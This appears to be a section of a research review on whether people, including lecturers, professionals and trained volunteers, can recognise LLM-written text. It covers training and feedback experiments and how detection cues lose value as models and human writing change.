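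Fiedler and Döpke (2025) tested 63 university lecturers on excerpts resembling German theses and other academic writing. The lecturers recognised 57% of the AI texts and wrongly flagged 36% of the human ones. If one thesis in ten were AI-written and lecturers accused students at these rates, only about 15% of the accusations would be correct. According to a summary in *LLM or Human?* (2026), professional-level AI text was especially hard to classify, and detection software was also only slightly better than chance.

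The review by Ramos includes this study and many others with professional readers. Some of their results are below.

| Readers | Texts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 60 trainee teachers | Essays in the style of 17-year-old students | 49.9% correct |
| 17 medical school admissions readers | Personal statements | 56% correct |
| 20 experienced oral and maxillofacial surgeons | Research manuscripts of about 2,500 words | 54% correct |
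| 20 university instructors of English | English-to-Arabic translations | 28% chance of recognising a machine translation |
| 2 admissions raters for a physical therapy programme | Personal statements | 97% and 99% correct |

Ramos concluded that people are generally unreliable detectors. Accuracy was significantly above 50% in only two of the 24 results on text. But that count is too low, because Ramos calculated the margin of error from the number of readers and ignored how many texts each had judged. By that method, two readers who never made a mistake would have a confidence interval of about 34% to 100%, however many texts they read. The method therefore can't identify a small group of highly skilled readers like the panel.

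The review covers a wide range of professions, and the average scores are still low. The two physical therapy raters are an exception, but the AI statements they read could have been easy to spot, which might explain their result as well as any special ability would. The other professionals read texts from their own fields and mostly did about as well as ordinary readers in other studies.

### Why the results differ

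The studies differ in so many ways that comparing their scores directly can be misleading. The table shows the main differences between the studies that tested the effect of experience or individual ability.

| Study | Readers | Texts | Task | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and colleagues, panel | 5 frequent users for writing, chosen by score | Articles of roughly 700 words | Single texts | 91% |
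| Russell and colleagues, nonexperts | 4 people who did not use LLMs for writing | Articles of roughly 650 words | Single texts | 52% |
| Wang and colleagues | 19 people with expertise in language technology | Tweets, news, essays and other genres | Mostly pairs | 88% |
| Milička and colleagues, without feedback | Czech volunteers, many of them students | Passages of about 100 words | Pairs | 55% |
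| Chein and colleagues | Online participants | Posts of about 50 words | Single texts | 57% |

Longer texts contain more cues. Even among the short posts that Chein and colleagues used, people recognised the longer AI-written ones more often. But length does little to help readers who don't know what to look for. The surgeons had about 2,500 words to judge from and were right 54% of the time, and the nonexperts did no better with full articles.

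Genre and the instructions given to the LLM also affect how easily people detect its text. Russell and colleagues gave the LLM little more than a headline in their first two batches, so it wrote in its usual style. Milička and colleagues gave GPT-4o 500 words by a human author and asked it to continue in the same style, which probably hid many of the usual signs. The trainee teachers who scored 49.9% also judged essays written to imitate a particular kind of writer. By contrast, the Chinese annotators in Wang and colleagues' study scored 97% or more on student essays.

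The freelancers and the Czech participants also differed in pay and attention. The freelancers earned $2 per article plus bonuses, had a week for each batch and had to explain every verdict in writing. Many of the Czech participants were students earning course credit, and the researchers excluded 33 of the original 291 for failing attention checks. Fatigue may matter too, since Loth and colleagues found that accuracy declined after about 30 items. Money alone seems to have little effect, since the bonus that Jakesch and colleagues offered did not improve accuracy.

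None of this explains the gap between the panel and the nonexperts, who read the same first batch for the same basic pay and also had to explain their verdicts. The remaining possible explanations are differences between the people, including how the researchers chose them. A fairer test of the effect of use, which none of these studies ran, would give the same long articles to editors who regularly work with LLMs and editors who don't, and report every score.

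## Whether the skill can be taught and whether it lasts

If readers become good detectors by learning what AI text looks like, the skill should be teachable. Teaching experiments can also show cause and effect more clearly than comparisons between users and nonusers, because researchers decide who gets the training.

### Early attempts at training

In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) hired people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to judge stories, local news and recipes of just over 100 words. Each person rated five texts. Without training, they were right 57.9% of the time when the AI texts came from GPT-2, but only 49.9% when they came from the newer GPT-3.

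The team then tried three kinds of short training on the GPT-3 texts, each with 390 new people. One group read instructions to look for repetition and factual errors, and not to rely on grammar, spelling or style. Another judged three practice texts and saw the correct answer and a short explanation after each. A third group did the same with three pairs of texts, each with one text by a person and one by GPT-3.

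The rates in the table are averages over the three genres. The false positive rates are estimates based on how often people answered "human", assuming half the texts were AI-written.

| Training | Accuracy | True positive rate | False positive rate | Share of "definitely" ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 36% | 35% | 50% |
| Written instructions | 52% | 39% | 35% | 49% |
| Practice texts | 55% | 50% | 39% | 65% |
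| Practice pairs | 53% | 50% | 45% | 53% |

Only the practice texts led to a statistically significant improvement in accuracy overall, and the improvement was not significant within any single genre. Accuracy rose most on stories, from 48% to 57%, perhaps because the examples dispelled the belief that machines can't write creatively. Training with pairs mostly made people more suspicious, since they flagged more of both the human and the machine texts. The practice texts also raised confidence far more than accuracy, so training teachers with a handful of examples could make them overconfident.

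*Real or Fake Text?* (Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues, 2022) gave readers much more practice. Students on an artificial intelligence course at the University of Pennsylvania played a game in which each passage began with human-written sentences and usually switched to AI-written ones, mostly from versions of GPT-2. Players saw one sentence at a time and had to spot the switch. They earned five points for picking the first AI-written sentence, fewer for a late answer and none for an early one. After each round, the game showed them which sentences were AI-written.

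Over 21,646 rounds, players found the exact point where the text switched from human to AI writing 23.4% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. They averaged 2.08 points a round, but a few of those who played more than 20 rounds averaged over 3.8, so readers already differed widely before ChatGPT was released.

Students in one section of the course received a fixed amount of extra credit and basic instructions, and their scores did not improve with practice (a correlation of −0.06 between rounds played and score). Students in the other section earned credit in proportion to their points and received a detailed guide to common LLM errors, with annotated examples. Their scores improved with practice (a correlation of 0.42). Both sections saw the correct answers, so feedback alone was not enough here. But the experiment can't separate the effect of the guide from that of the incentive, and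 the sections may have differed in other ways. In a survey afterwards, whether students had read the guide predicted their scores better than any other answer, though keen students may have been more likely to read it.

### Learning from feedback

The best evidence that people can learn comes from the Czech experiment by Milička and colleagues. They randomly assigned the 254 volunteers to two groups. One group learned after each pair of texts whether they had correctly picked the human one, and the other got no feedback until the end. Over 17 scored pairs, the feedback group was right 65.1% of the time and the other group 55.4%. A gap this large over more than 4,300 judgements is very unlikely to be luck, and random assignment makes it hard to attribute to differences between the people in each group.

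Only the feedback group improved as the test went on. Milička and colleagues measured its progress in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of a right answer divided by the probability of a wrong one. The log-odds rose by 0.053 per trial. For a reader who starts at 55%, 16 more trials would have this effect:

Start: ln(0.55 / 0.45) ≈ 0.20

After 16 more trials: 0.20 + 16 × 0.053 ≈ 1.05

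Probability of a right answer: 1 / (1 + e^−1.05) ≈ 0.74

Such a reader would reach 65% about halfway through, which fits the feedback group's overall average. If progress continued at the same rate, the reader would reach 90% after about 22 more trials, but there is no evidence that it would and some reason to doubt it.

Part of the improvement seems to have come from unlearning mistakes. Participants initially believed that AI text is stiff, and they tended to assume that the more readable text of a pair was the human one. GPT-4o can write fluent, relaxed prose, so both beliefs led to errors. Readers can drop a false belief after a few corrections, but this only prevents one kind of error. To improve further, they have to find signs that do distinguish the texts, which may take much longer.

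Feedback also improved calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. Without feedback, participants made the most errors when they felt most confident, but this problem largely disappeared in the feedback group. This may matter as much as the gain in accuracy, because teachers are most likely to accuse a student when they feel sure. Even if someone's score does not improve, it is useful for them to learn from feedback that they can't judge a certain kind of text.

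Even the estimated 74% is well below the expert panel's average of 91%, although the panel judged much longer texts. The panel also judged texts one at a time, which is harder than comparing two. Under a standard statistical model of such judgements, 74% on pairs corresponds to about 68% on single texts. The Czech experiment used only one LLM, and Milička and colleagues did not retest participants weeks later, so it is unclear whether the improvement would carry over to other models or last.

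Practice without feedback seems to help little. In the TURING study, readers made about 37 usable judgements each, apparently without feedback. Kalashnikova and colleagues found a learning effect of 0.1 to 0.2%, which they called practically negligible. Even if that means percentage points per text, it is only about a tenth or a sixth of the Czech rate. Loth and colleagues reported better accuracy over the first 15 to 20 judgements, but nearly all of their fragments were machine-written, so readers could have improved by answering "machine" more often.

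The likely reason is that readers who never learn the right answer can't tell a good cue from a bad one. Someone who thinks stiff writing comes from an AI will label stiff texts as AI-written and feel that the theory works. Practice then strengthens the habit, whether or not the theory is correct.

But feedback didn't help people judge the freelance profiles that Jakesch and colleagues used, nor did it help the Pennsylvania students who had no stake in their scores. The profiles may have been too short to learn from. Feedback may also be more informative when readers see both texts of a pair, because they can compare them. The amount of feedback matters too. At the rate of improvement in the Czech study, three practice trials would move a reader from 50% to about 54%, close to what Clark and colleagues observed. Their training may have had little effect mainly because it was so short.

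### Whether a written guide can teach people

A written guide would be cheaper than feedback, and Russell and colleagues have already compiled one from the panel's cues, after paying each member $45 for a list. There appears to be no published test of whether it helps human readers.

The guide had mixed effects on LLMs. When GPT-4o reasoned before answering, the guide raised its true positive rate from 42% to 78%, but also its false positive rate from 2% to 10.7%. When it answered directly, the guide raised its true positive rate only from 71.3% to 76%. For o1, another OpenAI model, the guide lowered the true positive rate, averaged over the five batches, from 63% to 47% when it answered directly and from 54% to 45% when it reasoned first, although o1 also stopped flagging human articles. A list of cues leaves readers to judge how much weight each one deserves, and the two models evidently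 applied it very differently, as people might too.

The closest test on people used a much simpler text. In *Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?*, Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Muttreja and colleagues (2026) showed 50 psychology students 20 excerpts from conversations between doctors and patients. Half of the replies came from doctors acting as patients and half from GPT-4o. Half the students first read a four-sentence hint that a computer's replies tend to be more formal, sometimes longer, and less likely to repeat words or include fillers such as "um".

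Students with the hint were right 68.3% of the time, compared with 55% for the others. They caught 51.7% of the AI replies, compared with 32.2%, and their false positive rate was about 15%, compared with 22%, a difference that could be due to chance. The gain in accuracy is larger than Clark and colleagues got from written instructions, and because false positives did not rise, it reflects more than added suspicion. But the hint came from an analysis of similar conversations, and it pointed to a feature of transcribed speech that an edited article or essay would not contain. The result shows that a few accurate sentences can help when the texts differ in an obvious way, but the panel's guide would have to help with subtler differences.

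Russell and colleagues expected that training would improve even the panel, since each member overlooked signs that others noticed. That is plausible for individual readers, but training could also weaken the majority vote, which benefited from members noticing different signs. If all five learned from the same guide, a text that avoided the signs in it might fool them all.

### How long learned cues stay useful

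A cue that works on one LLM may fail on the next. Annotator 3, who took contractions and slang as signs of a human author, did well until o1-pro began to use both. The names that Annotator 1 had noticed in articles by GPT-4o and Claude also helped less with o1-pro, which more often used the names of real people. But new cues can replace old ones. The panel found that the humanised o1-pro articles gave people titles such as "Dr." and "Prof." much more often than journalists do. The four members other than Annotator 3 coped with o1-pro because they had other cues, so a reader who knows many cues is probably more reliable than one who depends on a few.

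Users can also remove many of an LLM's stylistic patterns by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a small set of examples. In *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) fine-tuned several models on up to 2,000 ordinary tweets, for between 3 cents and $26 per model, and had each model write tweets about controversial topics such as Brexit and abortion. The standard version of GPT-4o wrote longer tweets than people do and used far more emojis, but the fine-tuned version almost matched people on both measures.

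In a test with 250 people recruited on Mechanical Turk, judges were right 61.2% of the time when the AI tweets came from standard GPT-4o and 53.9% when they came from the fine-tuned version. The accuracy of the detection software GPTZero fell further, from 94.5% to 49.4%, which is no better than chance. A detector that the researchers trained on the fine-tuned model's tweets still reached 71.6%, so some faint signs remained. The judges were ordinary online workers reading very short texts, so the experiment doesn't show how well people who often use LLMs for writing would do, or whether fine-tuning would hide as much in a full article.

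Text by current LLMs still contains usable signs that an LLM wrote it. Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts*, had 15 LLMs from three generations write texts and then judge one another's work. Texts by the 2026 models were generally harder to detect, but the best detector, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, averaged 99.2% accuracy across all the writers. This result doesn't show that people can see the signs.

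Some recent models may also write more like one another. When Desai and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5.2 which company's model had written a text, it named the right company for most texts by earlier versions of the Chinese models Kimi and Qwen. But it attributed nearly every text by the newer Kimi K3 to Claude, and most texts by Qwen3.8 27B to OpenAI's GPT models. If newer models are converging on the style of Claude and ChatGPT, readers who know those two would have an advantage in detecting text by other models. Fable 5.2 may also have made these errors because its training data contained less about newer models.

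Recent tests with human judges give only indirect evidence. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), a study of LLM use by survey respondents, two raters looked for AI-written answers. 80% of their suspicions matched the results of automatic checks, but the raters accepted 11 participants whom the main checks had flagged. The researchers thought the raters did well mostly because people who use LLMs to answer surveys don't yet try to hide it. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), an experiment that 36 people in Finland completed in May 2026, judges put written questions to a person and an LLM and chose which one was human. The LLM passed this test. Neither study selected judges for their use of LLMs in writing, and both used answers to questions instead of articles.

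Human writing may be changing too. *A Penny for Your Prompts* cites research suggesting that it has begun to resemble LLM output, which would make cues less reliable even if LLMs stayed the same. Suppose a word appears in 40% of AI-written articles and 4% of human ones, and one article in ten is AI-written. An article containing the word then has about a 53% chance of being AI-written. If human writers start using the word in 20% of their articles, the chance falls to 18%. Readers who still relied on the word would catch as many AI articles as before, but would wrongly flag five times as many human-written ones. This could affect skilled readers as well, because the expert panel mentioned vocabulary more than any other cue.

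No published study appears to have retested the panel, or any similar group of people who often use LLMs for writing, on the models of 2026. Frequent users may find it easier to keep up than someone who once took a course, because every draft they request is a new sample of text they know a model wrote. But they may not see text they know a person wrote as regularly, and they would need to in order to notice changes in how people write.
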